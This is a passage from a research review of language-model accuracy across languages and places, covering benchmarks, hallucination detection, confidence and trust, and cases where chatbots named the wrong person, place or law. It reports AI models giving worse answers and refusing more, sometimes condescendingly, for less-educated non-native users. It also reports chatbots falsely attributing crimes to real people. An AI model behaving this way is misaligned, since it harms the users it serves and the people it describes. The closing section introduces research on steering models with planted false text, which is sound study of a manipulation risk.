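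The size of the drop depends on how the questions were sorted. A question counts as locally embedded if GPT-5.5 judged that people would usually need local sources to answer it. In a sample of 100 questions, its labels matched those of human annotators about 80% of the time. GPT-5.5 was also one of the models tested, and it may have tended to label questions as locally embedded when it did not know the answer, which would exaggerate the drop. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of how widely a fact is documented.

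They then counted a question as "dark" if the models as a group did no better than chance (25%) in both the original language and English. Of the questions about fixed facts tied to a place, 13.6% were dark overall, compared with 34.2% for Ghana, 30.0% for Nigeria and 25.3% for Ethiopia. This looks like the knowledge effect again, across a much wider range of subjects than official statistics.

However, some of these questions may be faulty. A group of models that doesn't know a fact should score around 25%, yet on about half of Nigeria's dark questions they scored significantly below that. They must have chosen the same wrong option, perhaps because it was more famous or because the answer key was wrong. Scores in two languages make a wrong answer key hard to rule out. No model got more than 32% right in Galician, which is so close to Portuguese that current models should read it easily.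 In Oromo, an Ethiopian language, the best score was 27%, although an older Gemini model got 76% on a different set of Oromo questions. Translation can also hide knowledge. If GPT-5.5 misunderstood a question in a small Nigerian language, its English translation would be wrong too, and the models would fail both versions because of language rather than missing facts.

Romanou and colleagues warn against ranking countries by these scores, because each country's questions come from exams that differ in difficulty. Comparing two versions of the same question is safer. On questions tied to a region, all four commercial models did better in the original language than in English, by 4.3 to 9.7 points, while 18 of the 20 open-weight models did better in English, by up to 11 points. The two exceptions were the largest models in Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 families.

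Open-weight models do worse outside English mostly because their general skill in other languages is weaker. Of the regional questions that Qwen 3 32B answered correctly in English, it missed 32.7% in the original language. For questions with the same answer everywhere, on subjects such as mathematics and physics, the figure was 26.9%. Only the 5.8-point difference is specific to regional facts, and no other model in the study had a larger one.

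### Why the benchmarks disagree

A third benchmark seems to contradict Afolabi and colleagues directly. For *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026), native speakers in 12 countries wrote roughly 7,500 questions on everyday culture, each with a picture, in English and in one of 15 African languages. The researchers conclude that language understanding is the main limitation.

| | Afolabi and colleagues | Tonja and colleagues | Romanou and colleagues |
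|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Official statistics | Everyday culture, with pictures | Exams and licences |
| Answers | Free text | Multiple choice and free text | Multiple choice |
| Languages besides English | 4 Nigerian | 15 African | 91 worldwide |
| English version | Native speakers | Native speakers | GPT-5.5 |
| Same questions about a foreign country | Yes | No | No |
| Score in local languages compared with English, strongest models | 1 to 6 points lower on Nigeria | 2.4 points lower (multiple choice) | 4.3 to 9.7 points higher on regional questions |

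Tonja and colleagues reached their conclusion by comparing the gaps in scores between English and African languages on culture questions, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and a test of general knowledge. For the five models they compared, the gap was 2 to 19 points on the culture questions and 13 to 47 points on the sentence test. They treat the culture gap as a measure of missing cultural knowledge and the sentence-test gap as a measure of weak language skills.

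But both numbers measure the effect of changing the language. Missing cultural knowledge would lower the scores in English as well. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, missed 21% of the multiple-choice questions in English and only 2.4 points more in African languages. When it had to write its own answer, it scored 38% in both. Language hardly mattered for this model, so most of its errors had some other cause. That cause could be missing knowledge, hard questions or difficult pictures, and the study has no matching questions about another country that would separate these causes.

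In the same data, the language effect is severe for weaker models. Gemma 3 12B fell from 19% in English to 7% in African languages when it had to write its own answers. The effect is much smaller for strong models, and Tonja and colleagues tested mostly weak ones, so the two studies largely agree once weak and strong models are compared separately.

Afolabi and colleagues instead explain the disagreement by subject. They argue that models have most of the facts about everyday culture, so the remaining errors come from language, whereas models lack the statistics in any language. That may be part of the explanation, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 38% in English does not suggest that it had most of the relevant cultural facts. The answer format matters more here. The same model scored 79% on the same English questions when it could choose from four options, which people seldom give a chatbot.

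The advantage that Romanou and colleagues found for local languages is harder to explain. One possible explanation is translation, since GPT-5.5 produced the English versions and people checked few of them. The name of a dish or a ritual can lose its meaning in English, which makes the question harder for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. The commercial models scored 2 points higher in the original language even on questions with the same answer everywhere, where local knowledge doesn't help. That gap must come from the English versions or from prior exposure to the original exams. The advantage on locally embedded facts was 8.5 points, so translation would have to lower scores about four times as much there to explain all of it. That is possible, given how many local terms such questions contain.

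The other possible explanation is that the advantage is real and that, as Aggarwal and colleagues proposed, a question in the local language brings out facts the model learned in that language. This would explain why Afolabi and colleagues found no such advantage. Nigeria's statistical agencies publish in English, so the model has no Yoruba source to learn from, whereas a Turkish exam question about Turkish folk music has plenty of Turkish text behind it. The choice of languages may also contribute, since most of the 91 have much more digital text than Yoruba or Igbo. Professional translations of a few hundred locally embedded questions would help show how much of the advantage is real. To the extent that it is, tests in English alone overstate the knowledge effect for countries with a large literature in their own language.

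### What to expect from newer models

The strongest models in these studies were GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and newer ones have since appeared. The language effect is probably smaller in the newer models, because among those tested, the more capable models had a much smaller effect, at least in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Increasing size alone may not reduce the effect, because Romanou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that larger open-weight models had a smaller gap between English and other languages.

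The knowledge effect, by contrast, was larger than average in the three best models in the study by Afolabi and colleagues. They far outperformed the other models on British and American statistics, but their lead was much smaller on Nigerian statistics. In English, their gap between the countries was at least 37 points, compared with an average of 30 for all eight models. A newer model answering from memory is therefore more likely to have closed the gap between English and Yoruba than the one between Britain and Nigeria.

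## Invented answers, confidence and users' trust across languages

The benchmarks so far mostly show how often a model fails to give a fact, not how often it tells someone something false. A resident of Odanla may pay an invented fee if the model states it confidently, whereas "I don't know" would only waste a minute of their time.

### Errors per word and errors per answer

Free-text answers are hard to grade because one answer can contain a dozen claims, most of them true. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) graded such answers automatically in 30 languages. GPT-4 wrote 51,133 questions based on Wikipedia articles in those languages, and 11 open-weight models with at most 9 billion parameters answered them without access to the articles. Another language model, trained as a detector, then compared each answer with the article and flagged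 tokens as false or unsupported.

Because the detector makes mistakes, the researchers corrected its count:

HR = (P × H) / (R × N) × 100%

- HR is the hallucination rate, the share of all tokens that are hallucinated.
- H is the number of tokens the detector flagged.
- N is the total number of tokens in the answers.
- P is the detector's precision, the share of flagged tokens that really are hallucinated.
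- R is its recall, the share of hallucinated tokens that it flags.

Suppose the detector, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75, flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens as hallucinated. About 600 of those flags are right, and these are three-quarters of all the hallucinated tokens, so about 800 tokens are hallucinated, or 8%.

The models' average hallucination rates ranged from 7% to 12%. Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate of any language (5.8%), and Hebrew had the highest (16.8%). Across the 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with the amount of text in Common Crawl or the number of Wikipedia articles. This is evidence against the idea that models invent more in languages with less text.

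This evidence is not very strong, though. The questions came from each language's own Wikipedia, so the Sindhi questions were different from the Hebrew ones and may have been easier. People checked the detector in only five languages, all with plenty of text. For Sindhi, its precision and recall were measured on errors that GPT-4 had inserted.

The models wrote longer answers in the languages they handled better, so those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total, although the rate per token was no higher. Differences in length can change which language looks more reliable. Suppose an English answer makes 20 claims, each with a 5% chance of being false, and a Sindhi answer makes 5 claims, each with an 8% chance. Any given claim is more reliable in English, but if the errors are independent, the English answer has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of containing at least one false claim,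 compared with 34% (1 − 0.92⁵) for the Sindhi answer. The error rate per claim is the better guide to whether to believe a particular sentence, while the chance of an error per answer is the better guide to how often a user will come across something false.

Thoresen and Smart (2026) report both measures for four languages in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*. They gave five open-weight models a Wikipedia passage and a question that the passage answers, and a detector flagged tokens that the passage did not support. The table shows the percentage of answers with at least one flagged token, followed in brackets by the percentage of all tokens flagged.

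| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7 (3) | 17 (9) | 52 (17) | 60 (36) |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 (1) | 4 (3) | 12 (8) | 26 (17) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3 (2) | 6 (5) | 13 (8) | 27 (20) |
| Cogito 32B | 1 (1) | 6 (5) | 9 (7) | 18 (18) |
| Cogito 70B | 3 (2) | 6 (5) | 8 (7) | 19 (15) |

Every model did worst in Icelandic, the language with the least text of the four. How the models compare in Icelandic also depends on the measure. Qwen3-14B had a slightly smaller share of flagged tokens than Cogito 32B (17% against 18%), but a larger share of its answers contained at least one (26% against 18%).

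This test shows whether a model sticks to a text it has just read, which matters for retrieval, but it doesn't show what the model remembers. The Icelandic figures may also be too high. The detector was trained on errors that GPT-5-mini had inserted, and Thoresen and Smart expect it to raise more false alarms in smaller languages. Models also split Icelandic words into more tokens, which gives the detector more chances to flag text by mistake.

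An earlier study, *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024), also found a gap between languages. It compared biographies that models wrote in 19 languages with Wikipedia, and hallucination rates varied most between languages with a lot of text and those with little. The result from ul Islam and colleagues therefore differs from the others. It may still be compatible with small models' poor scores on short questions in weak languages, because a model writing freely can leave out what it doesn't know. None of the three studies tested a leading commercial chatbot.

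### Whether detectors weaken as much as models

If software could reliably flag invented answers in Urdu or Amharic, a chatbot could withhold them, and a model's weakness in those languages would do less harm. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on four Mistral and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The best detectors were small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it answers. The others repeat the same question several times and treat disagreement among the model's answers as a warning.

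A detector's score, called AUROC, is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. The next table shows how far the average scores fell from their English levels when the classifier was trained on the language being tested.

| Questions | Language | Fall in the models' accuracy | Fall in the detector's AUROC |
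|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Hindi | 58% | 10% |
| Capitals | Bengali | 64% | 6% |
| Capitals | Urdu | 66% | 11% |
| Science exams | Hindi | 31% | 12% |
| Science exams | Bengali | 31% | 18% |
| Humanities exams | Hindi | 30% | 16% |
| Humanities exams | Bengali | 36% | 22% |

Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors weaken much less than the models themselves, which holds for simple facts but not for exam questions, where both weaken about equally. It is fairer to compare how far each score exceeds guessing, because a useless detector still scores 50% while a model that knows no capitals scores close to zero. On capitals in Urdu, the detector loses about 30% of its advantage over guessing and the models lose 66%. On humanities exams in Bengali, where guessing among four options scores 25%, both lose about 60%.

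These detectors also need labelled examples in the user's language. When Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on English alone, its average AUROC on capitals was 80% in English but only about 52% to 56% in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, barely above chance. Training on all five languages recovered most of the loss.

Invented answers may be even harder to detect in Amharic. In *MULTIHALUDET*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) built a more elaborate detector and tested it on two older 7-billion-parameter models. Its AUROC was about 98% in English and 86% to 89% in Bengali, but only 73% to 79% in Amharic, where the best rival methods scored 53% to 62%. They did not compare these results with the models' own accuracy in each language, so it is unclear whether detection or accuracy fell further outside English.

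In *Halluverse-M³*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models a correct text next to a copy with one planted error and asked what type of error it was. On question-answering items, every model was 7 to 9 percentage points less accurate in Hindi than in English. The best, GPT-4o, scored 88.6% in English and 81.2% in Hindi, though it had an advantage because it had planted the errors. In Hindi it correctly classified 89.6% of swapped names but only 67.4% of wholly invented statements. The task is easier than detecting errors in real use, where there is no correct copy to compare with, so these scores are weak evidence of how many errors a model would catch in practice.

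### Guessing when the answer is missing

Most benchmarks reward guessing, but AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, penalises it. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) explain in *AA-Omniscience*, models answer expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and business without being able to search. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

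incorrect answers / (incorrect + partly correct + unanswered)

In other words, it is how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one.

The best current models differ widely on this measure. The lowest rates on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at the start of November 2026 were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, 68%. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it did not get right. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

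The hallucination rate can also be used to roughly estimate how much more harm guessing does where coverage is thin. If a model with a hallucination rate of 50% answers 80% of questions about one country correctly and 20% about another, it gives false answers to 10% of the questions about the first and 40% about the second. With a rate of 4%, those shares would be 0.8% and 3.2%. This assumes the model is equally cautious about both countries, which the test does not establish.

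It also does not show whether the cautious models stay cautious in Hausa. The example questions are in English, and the only languages in the published breakdown are programming languages. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis reports multilingual ability separately, using multiple-choice questions that do not measure abstention.

*HealMed* (2026) counted how often four models declined to answer open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 1.5% of the questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, but none in English. GPT-5.4, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash refused almost none in any language. This improves access to information, but it also means that when these models lack the answer in Swahili, they nearly always write something anyway. The count excludes answers that express doubt but still offer information, so the refusal rates may understate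 how cautious the models' answers were.

### How sure an answer sounds, and who believes it

A hedge such as "I think it's" warns readers only if models hedge when they are likely to be wrong and readers take notice. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested both conditions. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and prompted them to say how sure they were. Native or advanced speakers rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and classifiers trained on those ratings labelled the Llama answers.

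The models' wording broadly matched how speakers of each language usually express confidence. GPT-4o used weak phrases in 59% of its Japanese answers, and strong phrases in 80% of its Mandarin answers and 42% of its English ones. When it sounded certain, it was wrong 11% of the time in English, about 15% in German and Japanese, 16% in French and 18% in Mandarin.

Lower accuracy probably explains most of that difference. GPT-4o got 19% of all the questions wrong in English and 22% in German, so its confident answers were somewhat more likely than average to be right in both languages. The smallest Llama model got only 23% of the German questions right, which is no better than picking one of four options at random. Its confident German answers could therefore hardly have been accurate, and 77% of them were wrong.

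For the second half of the study, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom also spoke English. Each participant saw 60 hard geography questions, half of them in English. Each question came with the start of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's…", but not the answer. Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. The researchers then multiplied how often people relied on confident phrases by how often GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong.

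| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who relied on a confident phrase (%) | 66.3 | 54.5 | 61.9 | 78.9 |
| GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong (%) | 11.3 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| Product, or "overreliance risk" (%) | 7.5 | 8.7 | 9.5 | 11.7 |

By this measure, a confident Japanese answer is about 1.6 times as likely to mislead as an English one. But the comparison ignores how often answers in each language sound confident. At most 41% of Japanese answers did, because 59% used weak phrases, so confident errors that people rely on would make up no more than 4.8% of all Japanese answers. The same calculation gives 5.1% for German, where 53% of answers used strong phrases, and 3.1% for English. Japanese then no longer stands out, although the calculation leaves out hedged answers, which participants also trusted more in Japanese than in English.

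The product also combines trust in replies to trivia questions with errors on exam questions. It assumes that people are as likely to believe a confident answer when it is wrong as when it is right, but a real reader would see the answer and might recognise it as absurd. Models also seldom say how sure they are unless asked. Earlier work in English found that people rely on plain statements more than on emphatic ones, so a plain "The fee is 50,000 naira" may be the most persuasive form.

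All the languages in the study have plenty of digital text. The results show that trust in the same kind of phrase varies between languages, but not whether Yoruba or Amharic speakers would trust a chatbot more or less than English speakers do.

### Worse answers for some kinds of user

A model's answer can also depend on who seems to be asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of an imaginary user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions in English. The biographies varied in the user's education, level of English and country of origin. Of the questions, 817 targeted common misconceptions and 1,000 came from science exams.

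On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all gave significantly fewer correct answers when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native English speaker. The drop was largest for people with both traits. On the science questions, Claude showed a clear drop, Llama a marginal one and GPT-4 no significant change. Country of origin mattered less. Among highly educated users, Claude did worse for Iranians but better for Chinese users than it did with no biography, while the other two models showed essentially no differences.

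Some of Claude's lower scores came from refusals. It declined to answer nearly 11% of the questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking. GPT-4 and Llama refused no more often than usual, so their lower scores came from wrong answers.

Neither missing knowledge nor the language of the question explains this, because the question was in the same English each time and the same model could often answer it for somebody else. The setting is artificial, though, since real users rarely introduce themselves with a biography, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies they generated lean towards caricature. Chatbots that remember details from earlier conversations might still show a similar effect.

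The three models are also more than two years old, and there seems to be no direct replication on current ones. The nearest newer study looks at how people write rather than how they describe themselves. For *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of skill, then gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open-weight models. Spelling and grammar mistakes hardly carried over into the answers, but poor vocabulary and organisation did. A one-point improvement in one aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised answer quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5.

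That would add up to at most about 0.4 points between the worst and best English on any one aspect, although several aspects usually improve together. The study used writing tasks such as emails, summaries and stories, so it does not show whether people who write weaker English get more false facts. Some of the loss may also come from requests that became less clear in translation. Still, the study makes it plausible that less fluent users continue to get worse service from newer models.

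### Whether people can check an answer

Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that misinformation will reach the people least able to identify it. The worry is reasonable, but their study had no human participants and did not measure anyone's ability to check an answer.

The studies that involved people provide only limited evidence. In the trivia experiment, participants chose to look the answer up 34% of the time after a confident phrase in English and 21% in Japanese. They only stated a choice, so the experiment does not show whether they would have found the right answer. In the study by ul Islam and colleagues, annotators in five languages marked errors in text with the Wikipedia page open, then judged whether each error would fool a reader. They rated 40.5% of the errors as likely to do so and 46.5% as unlikely. The researchers describe more than half of the errors as convincing, but that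 figure includes the 13% rated neutral.

How a user can check an answer depends on why it is wrong. A Yoruba speaker who gets the wrong British visa fee can check it on an official website if she reads English or knows someone who does, but people who use a chatbot in Yoruba because they don't know English cannot check it without such help.

When a fact is hardly documented anywhere, being nearby helps people check it more than knowing English does. A resident of Odanla can ask at the land registry, while a relative in London who wants to buy a plot in Odanla may find only the page that misled the chatbot.

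## Substitution: answers about the wrong person, place or law

In the overshadowing experiments, small models gave a common fact instead of a rare one. To find out whether models do this on ordinary questions, researchers have to read the wrong answers as well as count them.

### Whether wrong answers favour famous names

*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) examined six models' wrong answers to about 26,000 questions on who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. The models, all long since replaced by newer ones, were a 2023 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), Llama 3 8B and four Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

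The researchers measured an entity's popularity by its number of "sitelinks" in Wikidata, the database that connects Wikipedia's language editions. This is roughly the number of editions that have an article about the entity. A director with an article only in the Yoruba edition scores 1, even if she is famous in Nigeria.

Depending on the subject, about 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones, and the range for the other models was 44% to 79%. Ni and colleagues conclude that models tend to give familiar names when they fail to recall a fact.

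Chance alone could produce much of this. If a model that knows nothing about films picks directors at random from the same pool as the correct answers, about 50% of its wrong answers will be more popular than the right ones. Models also fail more often when the correct answer is obscure, which raises this share. If 80% of directors are better known than the correct one, a random wrong answer has an 80% chance of being more popular, and almost any wrong name for the registrar of Odanla would be more popular than the right one.

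Ni and colleagues did not calculate a chance level, but their other figures give some idea of where fame matters.

| | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer required | Director | Performer | City of birth |
| ChatGPT's accuracy | 94% | 72% | 35% |
| Median popularity of correct answers that ChatGPT gave | 28 | 64 | 132 |
| Median popularity of correct answers that ChatGPT missed | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
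| Median popularity of ChatGPT's wrong answers | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Other models' wrong answers that were more popular than the correct one | 48–64% | 44–60% | 69–79% |

On films, ChatGPT's wrong answers were typically much less popular than the right ones, the opposite of what a bias towards famous names would produce. The method may explain some of this, because names the researchers could not find in Wikidata scored zero, so an invented or misspelt director counted as obscure. On songs, the performers ChatGPT wrongly named were slightly more popular than the correct ones it failed to name but less popular than those it got right, a result that random choice could also have produced.

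Only the basketball answers clearly favour famous names. The wrong cities ChatGPT gave were more popular than the correct answers, including the answers to questions it got right, and it named the same cities repeatedly. But more players come from big cities, so a model that doesn't know the answer could sensibly guess one without confusing the player with somebody else. To establish substitution, researchers would have to check whether the wrong answer is correct for another entity, such as a more famous player with a similar name.

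The study also measured confidence, the average probability a model gave to the tokens of its answer. On films, the five open-weight models tended to be more confident in wrong answers that were more popular, while ChatGPT tended to be slightly less confident in them. ChatGPT was more confident when its wrong answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as the film or song in the question. For example, a model may name a film's producer instead of its director. Such an association can lead to a wrong answer even when the wrong person is no more famous than the right one.

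### Shared, respelled and translated names

Names cause confusion because many refer to more than one thing. *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) tested models on words that are also company names.

When a name could mean either a person or a company, every model favoured the company. When it could mean an animal or a fruit, every model favoured that ordinary meaning. The models had shown knowledge of both meanings, so a model can use the wrong meaning even when the right one is available to it. The test used models from 2024 and did not cover two people with the same name.

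In a Canadian lawsuit, the musician Ashley MacIsaac alleges that Google's AI Overview, the summary above search results, confused him with a man who shares his surname and described MacIsaac as a convicted sex offender. According to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, he says he found out when a First Nation, an Indigenous community, cancelled one of his concerts. He filed the claim in February 2026, and no court has tested it.

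Writing a name differently can make it identical to other names or words. Yoruba uses accents and dots under letters to tell words apart, but people often leave them out when typing. The words for money (*owó*) and hand (*ọwọ́*) and the name of the town Ọ̀wọ̀ then all become "owo". Moving a name into another script can cause similar trouble. In tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, Llama-3-70B treated the Hindi spelling of Dijon as Rio de Janeiro, though this single example doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

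Translation has been studied more systematically. SemEval-2025 Task 2, a competition for research teams, required systems to translate English sentences containing names of films, books, foods, places and people. The task covered ten target languages, according to Abubakar, Abdulkadir and colleagues (2025) in *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2*. The organisers linked each name to its Wikidata entry, and *Enhancing Entity Aware Machine Translation with Multi-task Learning* (2025) shows that a sentence could have several acceptable translations.

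The correct name in another language is often not a literal translation. *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025), by a team at Samsung Research, gives the example of the film *Night at the Museum*, whose Korean title means "The Museum Is Alive". The team cites Conia and colleagues (2024) on why names need special treatment. It also found that a language model given the right name from Wikidata did not always use it, so the team added a step in which the model revises its own translation.

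A mistranslated name becomes a substitution only if the wrong name belongs to something else, or if a chatbot searches for it and answers from whatever it finds. The competition measured only translation from English. Errors could also occur in the other direction, such as when software translates a Yoruba speaker's question about a local official into English before searching.

### Which country's law

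A model can confuse one country's laws or public services with another's even when their names differ, because many countries share a language. For example, a Nigerian who asks in English about unemployment insurance has not specified which country she means.

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short topics of this kind in English and Mandarin Chinese, without naming a country. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat. An annotator recorded whose rules each of the 2,520 answers assumed, without seeing which model had written it. A second annotator agreed on 83% of a sample of 150 answers.

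The next table combines all seven models. "No single country" means that the answer compared several countries or stayed general.

| Instruction to the model | English: US rules (%) | English: no single country (%) | Chinese: China's rules (%) | Chinese: no single country (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 | 51 | 48 |
| Be helpful, direct and concise | 25 | 73 | 45 | 53 |
| Give only one answer | 75 | 9 | 53 | 43 |

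The models handled most English questions cautiously unless the instruction demanded a single answer. They then assumed American rules three-quarters of the time, and only 16% of their English answers used the rules of any country other than the United States or China, a share that covers Britain, India, Nigeria and everywhere else. In Chinese, about half the answers assumed China's rules whatever the instruction, which could mislead a Chinese speaker living in Germany.

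The language of the question mattered more than where the developer was based. When the models had to give one answer in English, the Chinese-developed models chose American rules 81% of the time, compared with 70% for the American-developed models.

These figures probably overstate how often real users get the wrong country's law. The prompts were bare phrases such as "Legal protections against discrimination", whereas people often mention where they live, and some chatbots can see a user's approximate location. The Chinese prompts also used simplified characters, which suggested a location because they are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. Wang and Suresh acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of language from that of translated wording or the companies' hidden instructions.

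Still, the mistake does occur outside experiments. Wang and Suresh cite a trade article from the 2026 tax season in which Canadian accountants described correcting AI advice that applied American tax rules. Canada's tax law is well documented in English, so missing text is an unlikely cause. Having a bigger neighbour that uses the same language seems to be enough to cause the error. The same tendency to assume the bigger country may also help explain why commercial models did worse in English than in the original language on INCLUDE-2.0's country-dependent questions, since translation can remove the clue to which country is meant.

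Naming the place in the question is therefore a useful test. If adding "in Canada" corrects the answer, the model had learned the right rule but applied the wrong one. If a resident adds "in Odanla" and still gets the Lagos fee, the model may never have learned the local fee.

### A court reporter, a father and a publisher

In 2024 the German journalist Martin Bernklau typed his name and home town, Tübingen, into Microsoft's Copilot to see how the chatbot presented his articles. He reads out some of the answers in a television report transcribed by alugha, a video-translation company. One answer described him as a 54-year-old charged with abusing children, and another as a 37-year-old drug addict who had escaped and taken a hostage. Copilot also gave his real address and telephone number.

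heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* explains that Bernklau had covered trials for decades and that the crimes were those of defendants he had written about. This is substitution because the details belonged to other people, as the two different ages also suggest. But the defendants were not better known than he was. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) attributes the error to the statistical link between his byline and the crimes. This resembles ChatGPT's confidence in names that appear alongside a film. German newspapers also tend to withhold defendants' surnames, so the reporter's may have been the only full name in many of the articles.

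Prosecutors rejected his criminal complaint because no human had written the statements. The answers disappeared after Bavaria's data-protection authority contacted Microsoft, then came back within days. His lawyer sent Microsoft a cease-and-desist demand, according to The Register's *Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered* (2024). *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, May 2026) reported that the journalist's legal action had initially failed.

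The case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, looks more like invention than substitution. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. This would be substitution if another man had committed the crime, but noyb, the privacy group representing Holmen, calls the output fake in its summary of the case and identifies no such man. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025) reports that the story included some true details, among them his home town. These details make the story more believable, and so does the sentence, because 21 years is Norway's usual maximum prison term.

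noyb (2025) filed a complaint with Norway's data-protection authority on 20 March 2025, arguing that OpenAI had broken the European rule that personal data must be accurate. It wants the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model. Ireland's regulator has since taken the lead. noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending 20 months after filing, with no new entry since June 2025.

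A German ruling offers firmer evidence of substitution because the court heard both sides. In January 2026, Google's AI Overview linked two related publishing companies to subscription scams when someone searched for one company's name and the German word for a scam, but the source it cited was about other firms. Later versions of the overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. In May, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) largely granted the publishers a preliminary injunction and held Google directly responsible because it considered the overview Google's own content. Google argued that customers had made similar complaints about the publishers themselves. It plans to appeal, and the ruling was not final when Security Management reported on it.

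Weak language coverage probably does not explain any of these errors, since German and Norwegian have plenty of digital text and the MacIsaac case arose in English. Sparse coverage of the particular person may well have mattered. Holmen was a private citizen, and Bernklau had written a great deal while other people had written little about him. That would be a knowledge effect, which could occur with an obscure person in any country.

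The cases also do not show that speakers of low-resource languages are equally safe. They became public because the people concerned learned of the errors and could complain or sue under European or Canadian law. A Yoruba-speaking official might never discover similar errors about herself, or might have nowhere to complain if she did.

### Comparing people who are equally obscure

None of these studies separates obscurity from language community. A fair test would compare, say, Nigerian and German local officials who have the same number of mentions online. Researchers would ask the same questions about both groups in English, then sort the wrong answers into invented facts and facts about someone else. If obscurity alone matters, models should substitute at similar rates for both groups, so a higher rate for the Nigerians would mean that something about their language community contributes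 to the errors. Repeating the questions in Yoruba and German would show how much the language of the question affects the rate.

Parts of this design already exist. *CrossLex* (2026), a benchmark covering the law of China, California and Germany, includes wrong options that use another jurisdiction's rule, which makes substitution easier to recognise. *Place Matters* (2025) compares legal answers for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, where the law is written in English. The researchers chose these cities to limit confounding factors, and they suspect that answers would differ more for places with lower-resource languages.

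The test would also need an estimate of how often wrong answers name a better-known entity by chance. Researchers could get this by shuffling the wrong answers among questions of the same type and counting how many still name one. If substitutions made up 20% of wrong answers in one group and 30% in the other, about 290 wrong answers from each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

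Matching people by fame, however, leaves out the main disadvantage of uneven coverage, which is that it makes more people and places obscure. Even if models treated a Nigerian official and a German official with five mentions each in the same way, Nigerians could still get more wrong answers about their own officials, because fewer of those officials would have even five mentions.

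## Experiments on steering models with false or one-sided text

Nobody intended most of the wrong answers described so far. But someone who wants a chatbot to give a particular wrong answer can put false text where the model will read it while answering, or where developers will collect it for training. If thin coverage makes a model easier to mislead, the same false text should change its answers more often for an obscure town than for a famous city, and more often in Yoruba than in English. Researchers can test this directly because they choose the text themselves.

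### Swapping one name for another

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answer a question and used software to replace the answer with another name. For example, they asked a model whom the United States fought in the First World War and gave it a passage stating that the country had declared war on Taiwan in 1917. Answering "Taiwan" would mean the model had followed the passage, while answering "Germany" would mean it had relied on its training. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage.

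They summarised the results as a memorization ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gives the swapped-in name. If a model gives the original answer 20% of the time, the swapped-in name 50% of the time and something else the remaining 30%, the ratio is 0.29.

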